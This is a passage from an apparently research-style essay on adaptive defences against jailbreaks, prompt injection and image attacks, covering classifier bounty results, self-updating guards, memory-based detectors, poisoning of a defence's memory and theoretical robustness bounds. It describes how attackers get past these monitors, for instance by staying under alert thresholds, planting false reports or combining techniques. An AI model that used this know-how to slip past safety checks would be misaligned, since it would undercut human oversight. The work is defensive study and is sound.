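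The table counts an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions:

| Version | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computation, relative to the first generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and response together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
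| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost clearly fell, but the gain in security is less certain. At the first generation's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious failures on average. If the attempts were independent, there would have been about a 12% chance of one or none. The attack teams, questions and payments also changed between some versions.

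Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. The bounty programme had also found none that fully defeated the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools. So even when paid attackers fail within a fixed programme, others with more skill or time may still succeed.

The final version's low refusal rate of 0.05% also applies to a particular model and setting, since Cunningham and colleagues measured it on one month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic set stricter filters for Claude Fable 5, a later model with much stronger hacking abilities. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model, a mistake Anthropic soon corrected.

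Fable 5 later needed another classifier for a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but the attack was already known when the classifier was added.

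## Can a defence learn from the first cases of a new attack?

A defence can often learn to stop a new attack from a few dozen cases or fewer, if later attacks resemble the first ones. Besides learning, the immune system recognises many pathogens on first contact. Most machine learning defences that their designers call immune-inspired mainly imitate the learning.

Suppose that an attacker tries a new method N times, that a share a of attempts succeed at first, and that an update after n attempts lowers this share to b. The expected number of successes is

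na + (N − n)b

With N = 1,000, n = 30, a = 90% and b = 2%, about 46 attempts succeed, 27 of them before the update. A defence that stopped half of all attempts from the start but never improved would let 500 through. Learning therefore helps most against attacks that many people copy, and little when the attacker needs only one success, which will almost certainly come before the update.

### Evolving an answer for each picture

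RAILS, short for Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, is an image classifier that imitates affinity maturation, the mutation and selection that improve antibodies during an infection. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *RAILS*, built it on deep k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels a picture by finding the training pictures that cause the most similar activity in a neural network. RAILS classifies a picture in four steps:

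1. Find the most similar training pictures in each class, taking the same number from every class.
2. Make many copies of them with small random changes.
3. Pick pairs of parents from the same class, favouring those most similar to the input. Combine their pixels, add more random changes, and repeat for up to 50 generations.
4. Let the 5% of examples most similar to the input vote on its label.

The similarity between x and x′ is −‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, where f(x) is the activity x produces in one layer of the network. Wang and colleagues expect descendants of the correct class to end up closest to the input, because an attack moves a picture only slightly away from its true class.

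Accuracy under a standard many-step attack on the pixels was:

| Pictures | Deep k-nearest neighbours | RAILS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 71.05% | 76.67% | 5.62 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 35.70% | 48.26% | 12.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.26% | 43.00% | 4.74 |

RAILS lost 2.6 points of accuracy on unattacked SVHN pictures and almost nothing on the other two sets. The team also tried a single-step attack and one that only queries the model, but they don't describe any of the three attacks as adapted to RAILS.

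The journal version, *RAILS* by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), comes closer to an adaptive test. One of its eight attacks targets the search for neighbours, though not the evolution that follows. That attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.5%, compared with 52.0% under the standard pixel attack. Another result suggests that all these figures are too high. AutoAttack did more damage than the standard attack to the ordinary network, but slightly less to RAILS. If it had found good gradients through the whole defence, it would probably have done more damage to RAILS too. This version of RAILS classified only 82% of unattacked pictures correctly, compared with 86.6% for deep k-nearest neighbours.

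Evolution may not be the main source of the gain. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in a test on one layer, accuracy under attack fell only from 59.2% to 55.7%. Starting with equal numbers from every class probably accounts for much of the remaining gain.

RAILS does all of this while processing a single picture, so it needs no earlier cases of the attack. It learns from experience in a separate step, by storing the most similar quarter of the evolved examples for later use. Adding 3,000 of these to the MNIST training data raised the accuracy of deep k-nearest neighbours under attack from 68.3% to 70.6%, without changing its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the stored examples evolved from attacked pictures, so this is weak evidence of learning from an attack.

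### Storing jailbreaks and retraining

The language-model system in *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns from attacks that have already worked. A small detector uses the model's internal activity at the end of each answer to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. If the detector flags the answer, the system stores the request with a refusal and fine-tunes the model on the stored pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not start refusing everything. In the published procedure, the model still returns the harmful answer that triggered the learning, although an operator could withhold it.

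One test used Figstep, an attack that puts a harmful request into an image as text. It succeeded every time against three undefended models. With the new system, it succeeded between 0.6% and 1.8% of the time over the whole test, and never in the second half. The system needed fewer than ten cases to learn to stop the attack, and the models refused at most 0.4% of harmless requests. The attack success rates count any answer that does not open with a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so they measure refusals more directly than harm.

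False alarms can reinforce themselves in a system like this, because every harmless request that the detector flags becomes training material for refusing similar ones. Fine-tuning can also damage the detector, which runs on the same network. Yu and colleagues therefore place the detector at an intermediate layer and fine-tune only the layers after it. On MM-SafetyBench, a more varied set of image attacks, one model with this arrangement refused 2.3% of harmless requests, compared with 10.7% for a simpler version without the separation.

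*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower process, which the security company Sangfor uses to update its commercial guard. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. If the threat is a new disguise, some harmless requests use the same disguise so that the guard does not learn to block everything written that way. If it is a new kind of harm, the harmless conversations cover the same topic.

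The system keeps every conversation that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some easier ones. It then trains a fresh guard on these and all the material kept from earlier updates. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand.

Updates reduced false alarms as well as misses. The original guard flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests, but the one updated for role-play attacks flagged only 1.7%. For gambling, the share of harmful requests caught rose from 43% to 99%, while false alarms fell from 18% to 1.5%. Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the training conversations were weak in that language.

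### Memories that need no retraining

*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) protects AI agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the agent will read. It gives the agent a library of records called antibodies. Each record describes what the attacker wants the agent to do, how the attacker tries to persuade it, and how the attack affects the user's task. The record also lists conditions that must hold, exceptions for harmless cases, and a response.

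When new text could influence the agent, a language model scores how well it fits each part of a record. The overall match is

C = G × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃) / 3

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the scores for the three parts of the description. G is the share of required conditions that hold, or zero if any exception applies. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with three of four conditions met give 0.6, which counts as a match if the record's threshold is 0.5. The agent then follows the stored response, which may be to delete the hostile text, block one action, change the plan or ask the user.

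The library can start empty. The system adds a record only after the user reports a successful attack that no existing record matched. If the user reports a false alarm, the system narrows the description, adds an exception or raises the threshold. Weng and colleagues tested this on streams of 80 attacks, with at most ten reports of each kind per scenario. The cumulative share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. On average, 1.75 of the first five attacks succeeded, compared with about three of the next 75. By the end, the libraries held an average of 2.44 records.

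Some early failures were unavoidable. In one benchmark, the user asks the agent to handle requests for a report but does not mention that sharing it outside the company needs approval. An outsider then asks for the report. No defence can apply this rule until the user reveals it, so the rule has to be learned. On that benchmark, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 95% of harmless tasks with or without AgentAntibody. On the more widely used AgentDojo benchmark, the same agent's success on harmless tasks fell from 70% to 63% with AgentAntibody.

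The evidence for memory is weaker for MAAG, a jailbreak detector presented in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025). MAAG stores the internal activity that prompts produce in a language model, with separate collections for attacks and harmless prompts. It labels a new prompt by finding the most similar entries in each collection and choosing the closer group. One language model then drafts a reply, and another checks the initial label before MAAG stores the result in its memory.

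The paper's summary reports 98% accuracy, but the averages over six kinds of attack range from 70% to 93%, depending on the protected model. For two of the five models, MAAG caught only 19% of harmful requests in Zulu. The pattern of scores implies that these tests contained only attacks, so they do not measure false alarms. Leng and colleagues report that false alarms were rare in separate tests with harmless prompts.

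Leng and colleagues tested MAAG without its memory comparison on only one model, Llama 2, and there the memory did not improve average detection. MAAG's two language models alone caught 71% of attacks, and the full system caught 70%. Memory helped against prompts that another language model had refined, but it lowered detection of requests written in Base64, a simple encoding, from 88% to 60%. In a different experiment, detection improved over ten rounds of attacks, but stayed flat when the memory could not update. Leng and colleagues report rounds instead of cases, so it is unclear how many examples MAAG needs. MAAG also adds about ten seconds to each query.

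### Does one lesson help with the next attack?

What a defence stores about past attacks affects which new ones it can stop. When Weng and colleagues stored the exact text of attacks instead of abstract descriptions, attack success on the benchmark with unstated rules rose from 2.5% to 100%. Each new attack broke the same rule in different words, so the stored text matched none of them.

Sangfor's updates also carried over to other versions of the same technique. The guard had F1 scores between 92 and 97 on three published attacks that were not in its training but used the disguises it had learned. F1 combines the share of harmful requests caught with the share of flagged requests that are harmful, on a scale where 100 is perfect.

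Carrying over to a different threat was much harder:

| New threat | Original guard | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| False claims about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

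The updates made the guard good at handling each known threat, but not much better at handling new ones. Updates for earlier threats raised its score on a later threat by 3 to 11 points, while the update for that later threat raised it by 11 to 74 points. Even after five updates, the guard still handled requests written in mathematical notation poorly.

Yu and colleagues found that how well a defence transferred to a second attack depended on which attack the model learned from first. A model that had learned to resist MM-SafetyBench also refused every Figstep attack without further training. A model that had learned only from Figstep still failed on 84.3% of MM-SafetyBench attacks, compared with 99.8% before any learning.

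### Attacks that nobody notices

None of these systems can learn from attacks they don't detect, so a weak detector delays learning. If a detector catches each case independently with probability d, the first detection takes 1/d attempts on average, and collecting k cases takes k/d. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, the detector initially caught only 18.2% of jailbreaks. At that rate, the first detection would take about 5.5 attempts and ten detections about 55. The model still learned to refuse nearly all attacks of that kind, because they kept coming and the detector improved with use.

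AdaptiveGuard, a system that Ming and colleagues used for comparison, adapts when a request looks unlike normal traffic. Physically dangerous misinformation and false claims about territory look like ordinary text, so its detector never flagged either, and the system did not adapt to them.

Sangfor relies partly on customers and staff to report such gaps. Its software also measures how much each conversation differs in meaning from the ten most similar training examples. It groups the most unusual conversations and alerts staff when a group reaches 30. An attacker who uses a method fewer than 30 times, or varies it enough to split the group, may never trigger this alert. LISYS could similarly miss attackers who stayed below its alarm threshold.

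### Poisoning the memory

Attackers can also influence a defence that learns from its users. They might try to get an attack stored as harmless, or get harmless requests stored as attacks until the system blocks legitimate work. Sangfor requires staff to confirm every threat before training begins, and Ming and colleagues keep this step partly to make such poisoning difficult.

AgentAntibody uses automatic checks instead. It removes names, accounts and web addresses from the part of a record used to recognise attacks, so that it describes a general pattern. It also replays the reported case and rejects an update that fails to correct the error. These checks can catch a badly written record, but they cannot establish that the user's report was honest or correct. The main experiments do not include false reports.

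Systems that label their own memories are more exposed. In Test-Time Immunization, someone who could repeatedly trigger the detector on an ordinary topic might teach the model to refuse that topic, although the ordinary questions in its training would work against this. RAILS can make a similar mistake without deliberate poisoning. Its stored examples keep the labels of their ancestors, so one misclassified picture can add many wrongly labelled examples to its memory.

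### Forgetting earlier attacks

Fine-tuning on a new attack can undo protection against an old one. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied this by introducing four attacks to a CIFAR-10 classifier in turn. At each stage, one version of the model trained only on the newest attack. Another did the same with a penalty on how far an attack could move the model's raw scores for the classes. The table follows accuracy on the two earliest attacks:

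| Newest attack in training | ℓ2 changes, no penalty | ℓ2 changes, with penalty | Pixel displacements, no penalty | Pixel displacements, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 changes | 69.7% | 69.8% | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| Pixel displacements | 45.5% | 62.2% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 70.5% | 69.2% | 11.2% | 47.3% |
| Recolouring | 66.5% | 61.6% | 3.9% | 25.8% |

Without the penalty, the model had lost nearly all its resistance to displacements by the end. The penalty reduced this loss. It also raised accuracy against displacements from 2.1% to 48.2% before the model had trained on any.

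Continuing to train on old attacks also helped. After all four stages, the model with the penalty resisted the worst of the four attacks on 19.2% of pictures if it had trained only on the newest attack each time, and on 34.9% if it had also revisited earlier attacks, favouring those that caused the most errors. A new model trained on the worst of all four attacks reached 37.4%, but training it took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole four-stage sequence and 3.4 for the last update. On two other picture collections, new models did better than updated ones.

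Sangfor avoids most forgetting by training each guard afresh on all the data it has kept. Its score on classical Chinese fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five updates. Yu and colleagues' model also kept its defence against Figstep, refusing every case when the attack returned after a run of MM-SafetyBench attacks.

### Recovery as a goal

New kinds of attack will keep appearing, and no existing image classifier resists all the known ones. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, therefore argue that researchers should judge a defence by how quickly it recovers as well as by what it prevents. They call this property adversarial resilience and define it by four conditions:

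- Error on previously seen attacks stays below a limit δₖ.
- Error when a new attack appears stays below a limit δᵤ, which may be higher.
- Within a time Δt of the new attack's appearance, an update brings the error back below δₖ.
- Error on ordinary inputs stays below its own limit throughout.

Without the limit δᵤ, a defence could fail completely on first contact and still qualify by recovering quickly. But the definition sets no values for its limits, so a weak defence can still qualify if its designers choose loose limits.

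Dai and colleagues also distinguish an easier problem from a harder one. In the easier one, the defender learns how the new attack works and can generate unlimited training examples, as in the experiments with four attacks on CIFAR-10. In the harder one, the defender sees only the altered inputs that attackers have submitted. The language-model systems are closer to the harder problem because they start from individual cases, although Sangfor's staff also add a description of the technique.

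Δt needs to be smaller when the attacker is faster. Sangfor's update takes 16 to 24 hours, during which an automated attacker sending one request a second could make 57,600 to 86,400 attempts. AgentAntibody can change its library after a single report, but somebody has to notice the damage first.

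## What can theory guarantee about attacks outside the training set?

Theory can guarantee protection against a new attack only if something connects that attack to what the defender can observe. The connection may be an assumption about how the model's internal features behave, or access to a program that can carry out the attack. Without such a connection, a model can resist every attack in its training and still fail completely against a new one.

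### A limit on the added risk

Dai and colleagues proved in 2022 that the added risk under a wider threat model depends on how much a model's features vary across it. Features are the numbers that a network computes from an input on the way to choosing a label. Split the model f into a feature extractor h, which computes these numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns them into scores for the classes. The variation of h across a threat model N is

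V(h, N) = average over x of [ maximum over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ]

For each input, find the two permitted versions whose features differ most, measure the distance between them, and average over inputs. If the defender trains against S and the attacker uses a wider threat model T that contains S, then

Risk(f, T) − Risk(f, S) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ is the most the scores can change per unit change in the features, and ρ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the scores.

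The proof compares the most damaging version of an input in T with the most damaging version in S. Both lie in T, so their features are at most as far apart as those of any two versions in T can be. The final classifier can stretch that distance by a factor of at most σ, and the loss by a factor of at most ρ. Averaging over inputs gives the formula.

The defender needs both low variation and low risk under the training attacks. A model whose output doesn't depend on its input has no variation, so attacks don't increase its risk, but with ten equally common classes it is still wrong 90% of the time.

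### What the defender has to assume

The defender cannot calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function exists. This is a function s for which

V(h, T) ≤ s( V(h, S) )

holds for every feature extractor that the defender might end up with. The function must rise with its input and approach zero as its input approaches zero. If it exists, the defender can lower the limit on the added risk by reducing variation across S, without knowing anything more about T. In plain terms, the assumption is that a model whose features hardly move under the known attacks will hardly move under the unknown one either.

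This assumption is sometimes false. If the defender trains only on unaltered pictures, S contains a single version of each picture, so V(h, S) is zero for every model. Variation under a real attack can still be large, so no expansion function exists. It could also fail for a model that stays steady under small pixel changes but reacts strongly to fog.

The assumption is easier to justify for linear feature extractors. Doubling the size of the permitted changes doubles the variation, so s(v) = 2v. Dai and colleagues prove that s is also a straight line when T adds a different kind of ℓp change, as long as the ratio between the extractor's strongest and weakest responses to a change is bounded.

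No such proof exists for ordinary neural networks, so the team measured variation in 315 snapshots of networks during training. When they doubled the permitted ℓ∞ change from 8/255 to 16/255, variation across the wider set, plotted against source variation, always stayed below a straight line. The team's published loss predictions imply that the line's slope was about 1.7. But measuring the slope requires access to T, and a line that fits these 315 networks may not hold for the next one. The fit was worse when the training attack was a small displacement of pixels, because variation under the other attacks rose steeply as soon as source variation was above zero. A defender would then have to make source variation very small before the limit fell much.

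### Does reducing variation help?

Variation regularisation adds λ × V(h, S) to the adversarial training loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each training step runs the usual attack and also searches for the two permitted versions of a picture whose features differ most. In most of the experiments, the features were the model's raw class scores.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last three columns, the attacker can also use the training attack, so the wider threat model includes the original one. In the final column, the attacker can choose from these attacks, larger ℓ2 changes and recolouring.

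| Training | No attack | Training attack | ℓ∞ changes of up to 12/255 | Pixel displacements | Best of all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| The same with regularisation | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 changes | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| The same with regularisation | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

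Regularisation clearly helped, with gains much larger than the differences between the three runs. But an attacker free to choose the attack still fooled the better model on 87% of pictures. A model of the same design trained on all four of the wider attacks reached 27.2% against them, compared with 10.6% and 11.3% for the two regularised models. Regularisation therefore gave about two fifths of the protection that training on the attacks did.

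The gain also depends on the training attack. With the penalty, a model trained on recolouring improved from 5.4% to 26.8% against small ℓ∞ changes, but only from 0.0% to 0.2% against displacements. A model's steady response to changes in colour is apparently a poor predictor of its response to changes in position.

Dai and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with 12 kinds of attack. Variation regularisation raised worst-case accuracy from 0.1% to 5.4% for a model trained on ℓ2 changes, and from 1.3% to 5.1% for one trained on ℓ∞ changes. A simpler penalty raised it further, to 6.2% and 8.4%. This penalty adds random noise to a picture and penalises the resulting change in the scores. It avoids searching for the worst case, which can triple the computation needed for training. However, the ℓ∞ model's accuracy against its own training attack fell from 51.0% to 40.6%.

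The success of random noise weakens the experiments' support for the theory. The bound concerns the largest difference an attacker can cause, but the noise penalty reduces a typical difference. The benefit may come more from generally steadier features than from reducing the exact quantity in the bound.

### How much does the bound promise?

The bound is usually too loose to guarantee any accuracy. For one model trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, the loss under the training attack was 0.93 and the variation was 4.90. With ρ = √2, σ = 1 and a slope of 1.72, the predicted limit for changes of up to 16/255 is

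0.93 + √2 × 1.72 × 4.90 = 12.85

Regularisation reduced the variation to 0.98, the predicted limit to 3.64 and the measured loss from 2.44 to 1.76. The prediction fell with the measured loss and came closer to it, but it still doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy. When a model mislabels a picture, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which makes the loss at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss above 0.69 is therefore possible even if the model gets every picture wrong. The predictions in Dai and colleagues' 2022 paper are all above that level, ranging from 1.16 to 18.52.

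In two cases, the measured loss was higher than the predicted limit (1.93 against 1.91, and 1.51 against 1.16). The theorem rules this out if the variation is calculated exactly, but the team estimated it with a search, which can miss the two most different versions of a picture. The calculated limit is therefore an estimate that a defender could not safely treat as a guarantee.

A tighter version of the bound replaces variation with the distance from each picture in T to the nearest one in S, measured in the model's features. Unlike the original, this bound correctly drops to zero when T and S are the same. It also sensibly measures how difficult a new attack is, since an attack that produces unfamiliar features lies further from S. The defender still needs T to calculate it.

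The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues removes the requirement that T contain S, so its bound can compare fog directly with pixel changes. The bound adds up how far each attack can move the scores from those for the unaltered picture. One of these distances is for the new attack, so the defender still has to assume that reducing the other distance will reduce this one too.

### Learning from an attack oracle

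A defender who cannot describe the possible attacks may still be able to use a program that finds them. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) calls such a program an attack oracle. The learner sends it a model and a labelled example. A perfect oracle either returns a permitted alteration of the example that fools the model or confirms that none exists.

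How much the learner can achieve depends on how many mistakes it might make while learning. Suppose a model labels a number by whether it is above some cut-off, and there are 1,024 possible cut-offs. A learner can predict the label given by most of the cut-offs that still fit the evidence. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, whatever order the examples come in. The lowest such limit that any learner can guarantee is the Littlestone dimension of the set of models, written L below.

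The simplest algorithm checks each training example with the oracle. Whenever the oracle returns an alteration that fools the model, the learner updates the model on it. The algorithm stops after a full pass without a failure. This must happen eventually, because each failure is a mistake and there can be at most L of them. Leaving out constant factors, the number of training examples needed is

m ≈ ( L + ln(1/δ) ) / ε

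for a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, and the number of queries is about m × L. With L = 10, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 1,300 examples and 13,000 queries.

If L is infinite, no algorithm can provide this guarantee. L is infinite when the cut-off can be any real number, even though such a cut-off is easy to learn in the ordinary setting and can be learned robustly if the learner knows the set of alterations explicitly. Montasser and colleagues thus show that a learner who doesn't know the threat model is at a real disadvantage, even with a perfect oracle to query.

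The calculation also requires that some model in the set resist every permitted alteration. When none does, a similar algorithm guarantees an error of at most twice the best achievable, plus ε. If the best model fails on 40% of inputs, the algorithm is only guaranteed to fail on no more than about 80%. A more complicated algorithm removes the factor of two, but the number of queries it needs grows exponentially with the number of examples.

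A perfect oracle shifts the problem of unknown attacks to whoever builds the oracle, who has to specify the permitted alterations. Perfect oracles are easy to combine, since the learner can cover several sets of alterations by querying an oracle for each in turn. But this covers only the union of the sets, so attacks that mix two kinds of change need another oracle.

### When the oracle can miss attacks

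Real attack programs are imperfect oracles, because they may miss an alteration that exists. The learner can keep attacking its current model, update it whenever an attack succeeds, and stop when one version has survived enough attempts in a row. With L = 10, there are at most 11 versions. A version that fails on 1% of attacks has about a 0.45% chance of surviving 537 attempts in a row, so the chance that any of 11 such versions passes this test is at most 5%. The process takes at most about 5,900 attacks.

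This guarantee covers only future attacks by the same program, and only if that program does not learn or change. A better program could find alterations from the same set that the first one missed. Montasser and colleagues list as an open question how to protect against a different attacker from the one used in training, the case that matters most for unforeseen attacks.

There is a proven limit on successful attacks even when attackers change their methods, if the defender can learn after release. Each time an attack succeeds, the defender must receive the altered input and its correct label. At most L attacks can then succeed in total, whatever the attacker does and whichever alterations are possible, as long as some model in the set resists them all.

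| What the learner can use | What theory guarantees | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect oracle | Low error against every attack in the oracle's set | Attacks outside that set |
| An imperfect oracle | Low error against the same attack program | Stronger or changed programs |
| Feedback on every successful attack | At most L successes in total | Up to L victims |

For large networks, L may be too big for the last guarantee to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit parameters has at most 2 to the power of 32 million possible settings. A method that halves the remaining settings after every mistake could allow up to 32 million successful attacks, and no computer could keep track of the settings that remain. The true value of L may be lower, but Montasser and colleagues say that their methods may not be easy to implement.

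Allowing the model to refuse to answer gives a different kind of guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) includes an algorithm that takes labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker may have chosen freely. It looks for alternative models that agree with the main one on the training examples but disagree with it on many test inputs, and it rejects the inputs they disagree about. This keeps errors low and rejects few ordinary inputs, without assuming any threat model. However, the system may reject most of the attacked inputs, which is acceptable for a spam filter but less so for a car that has to read a road sign.

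### Guarantees for language models

Guarantees that cover small changes to an input don't cover most jailbreaks. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives a limit on how often attacks succeed from how often a model's answer stays the same under small changes to the input. The limit holds only if the attacker changes the input by no more than a fixed amount, so it doesn't cover jailbreaks or prompt injection. In practice, models that are steadier under small changes often resist those attacks better too, but this isn't guaranteed.

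Theory can say more when the new attack is a longer version of an old one. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attacks that add a specially chosen string of text, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. Their limit on the error depends on

√(suffix length in the attack) / (suffix length in training)

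If attackers make their suffixes four times as long, the defender only has to double the training length to keep this ratio the same. The proof is for a highly simplified, one-layer model that solves regression problems. In experiments on five real language models, training on suffixes of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) reduced attack success by at least 30%, even for suffixes of 120 tokens.

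The relationship was less reliable for attacks that differed from those used in training. When Fu and colleagues tested the five models with the same attack method as in training, the correlation between this ratio and attack success was above 0.7 for every model. With other ways of choosing a suffix, the correlation disappeared for some models, in some cases because training had already stopped nearly every attack. They also tried PAIR, in which another language model writes the whole prompt. On one model, training with 20-token suffixes cut PAIR's success from 84% to 42%, but training with 50-token suffixes cut it only to 55%. Longer suffixes in training do not seem to help much against an attack that uses no suffix.

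### A budget spread over combinations

Attackers can also combine known techniques, which quickly produces more attacks than a defender can train on separately. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* that, without transfer, the protection from a fixed defensive budget shrinks proportionally as the number of possible combinations grows.

A small example shows how much depends on transfer. Suppose there are 20 attack components, such as role-play or translation into a rare language, and the defender has 20 units of effort to divide among combinations of them. One unit fully covers one combination, and less than a unit covers it partially. The defender spreads the effort evenly, because an attacker could choose any combination left uncovered.

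If attackers use only one of the 20 components at a time, the defender can assign one of its 20 units to each component and stop every attack. If attackers combine two components, there are 190 possible pairs, so each pair gets 20/190 of a unit and coverage falls to 10.5%. If they combine three, there are 1,140 possible triples and coverage falls to 1.8%.

Now let a quarter of the effort spent on one combination also count towards related ones. In Wu and colleagues' formula, contributions from different combinations add up, to a maximum of full coverage:

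coverage = min( 1, r × (1 + n/4) )

where r is the effort on each combination and n is the number of others related to it. Each pair shares a component with 36 other pairs, so the sum is 10/95 × 10, or 1.05, and every pair has full coverage. Each triple shares at least one component with 459 others, which gives a sum of 2.03 and full coverage again. But if triples have to share two components before anything carries over, only 51 others count and coverage is 24%.

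| Size of attack | Combinations | No transfer | Transfer if one component is shared | Transfer only if two are shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component | 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs | 190 | 10.5% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Triples | 1,140 | 1.8% | 100% | 24% |

The budget and the number of components are the same in all three columns, so the differences in coverage come from transfer. Pairs need a transfer rate of at least 23.6% for full coverage, and at 20% their coverage falls to 86%. If transfer between triples requires two shared components, even perfect transfer would give only 91% coverage.

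Adding up the contributions may overstate coverage, since training on many similar combinations could teach the same thing repeatedly. If the contributions instead act like independent chances to stop an attack, coverage with one shared component is 66% for pairs and 87% for triples, and coverage with two shared components is 21% for triples.

The example so far assumes that the defender knows all 20 components. Suppose an attacker invents a 21st and pairs it with an old one. The old component appears in 19 of the pairs that the defender prepared for, so the new pair receives 19 × 1/4 × 20/190, or half of full coverage. Recombination can therefore protect against a partly new attack if single components carry over. In this calculation, though, an attack made only of new components, whether one or two, receives no coverage.

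### What evidence could measure transfer?

In experiments, training against one image attack can clearly improve protection against another or weaken it, and language-model guards stopped anywhere from under half to nearly all of the strategies excluded from their training. The weakening conflicts with the formula, which does not allow effort on one attack to reduce protection against another. Most of these experiments also compare whole families of attack, so they cannot show how many shared components are enough.

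Researchers could test this more directly by training a defence on a random selection of pairs. They could then compare how much attack success falls on excluded pairs that share a component with the training pairs and on those that share none. Dividing each fall by the fall on the training pairs would estimate the transfer rate. Repeating this with triples that share two, one or no components would show which column of the table is most accurate. Training on one related pair, then five, then 20, would test whether the contributions add up.

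The test would need harmless requests written with the same components, to measure false alarms. At a transfer rate near 25%, it would also need about 1,900 independent attacks to get a standard error of one percentage point, which is barely enough to tell 25% from the 23.6% that pairs require. Attacks built from the same components tend to succeed or fail together, so the test would actually need more than 1,900. The attackers should also be free to revise their prompts after each failure.

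## Where does the comparison with immunity break down?

The comparison with immunity is weakest when a single failure is unacceptable, because a species can survive even if infections kill some of its members. The comparison is also of little help when a harmful input looks the same as a harmless one.

The researchers who first promoted the comparison recognised some of its limits early on. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) lists five aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity, availability, accountability and correctness. The immune system has only one, survival, which roughly combines integrity and availability. It doesn't protect secrets, and *Computer Immunology* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 1997) calls this probably the most important difference between immunity and computer security. *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*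 (Somayaji, 2007) adds that people give away their genome whenever they lose a hair.

The 1997 papers also warn that engineers who imitate immunity may copy its assumptions without noticing. For instance, the body can survive losing cells. One of the proposed designs treats each computer on a network as a cell that the system may isolate, restart or shut down, which works only if most of the computers are interchangeable.

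Somayaji replies that researchers have borrowed very little from biology, and their failures may only show that the field is immature. That was a reasonable defence in 2007, but adding more biology has not reliably helped since. For example, the evolution in RAILS and the memory in MAAG added little or nothing on average when the designers tested each system without it.

### Pathogens recombine parts too

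Pathogens can also produce great variety from a limited set of parts. *Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, covers itself with about ten million copies of a single protein. By the time antibodies against this coat have built up, a few parasites have switched to a different coat, and their descendants keep the infection going. Biologists call this antigenic variation.

According to *Antigenic Variation in Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite has more than 1,000 coat genes. The main malaria parasite has 60 comparable genes, and the bacterium *Anaplasma marginale* has as few as five. Only about 20% of the trypanosome's coat genes are complete, but it can copy pieces of the incomplete ones into the gene it is using, forming what is called a mosaic.

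In *Mosaic VSGs and the Scale of Trypanosoma brucei Antigenic Variation*, Hall, Wang and Barry (2013) followed this process in infected mice. Mosaics made up 6% of the distinct coat sequences they found before day 21 and 38% of those they found later. Of the 103 genes they identified as contributing to the exposed part of the coats, 43 were damaged and could not have produced a working coat by themselves.

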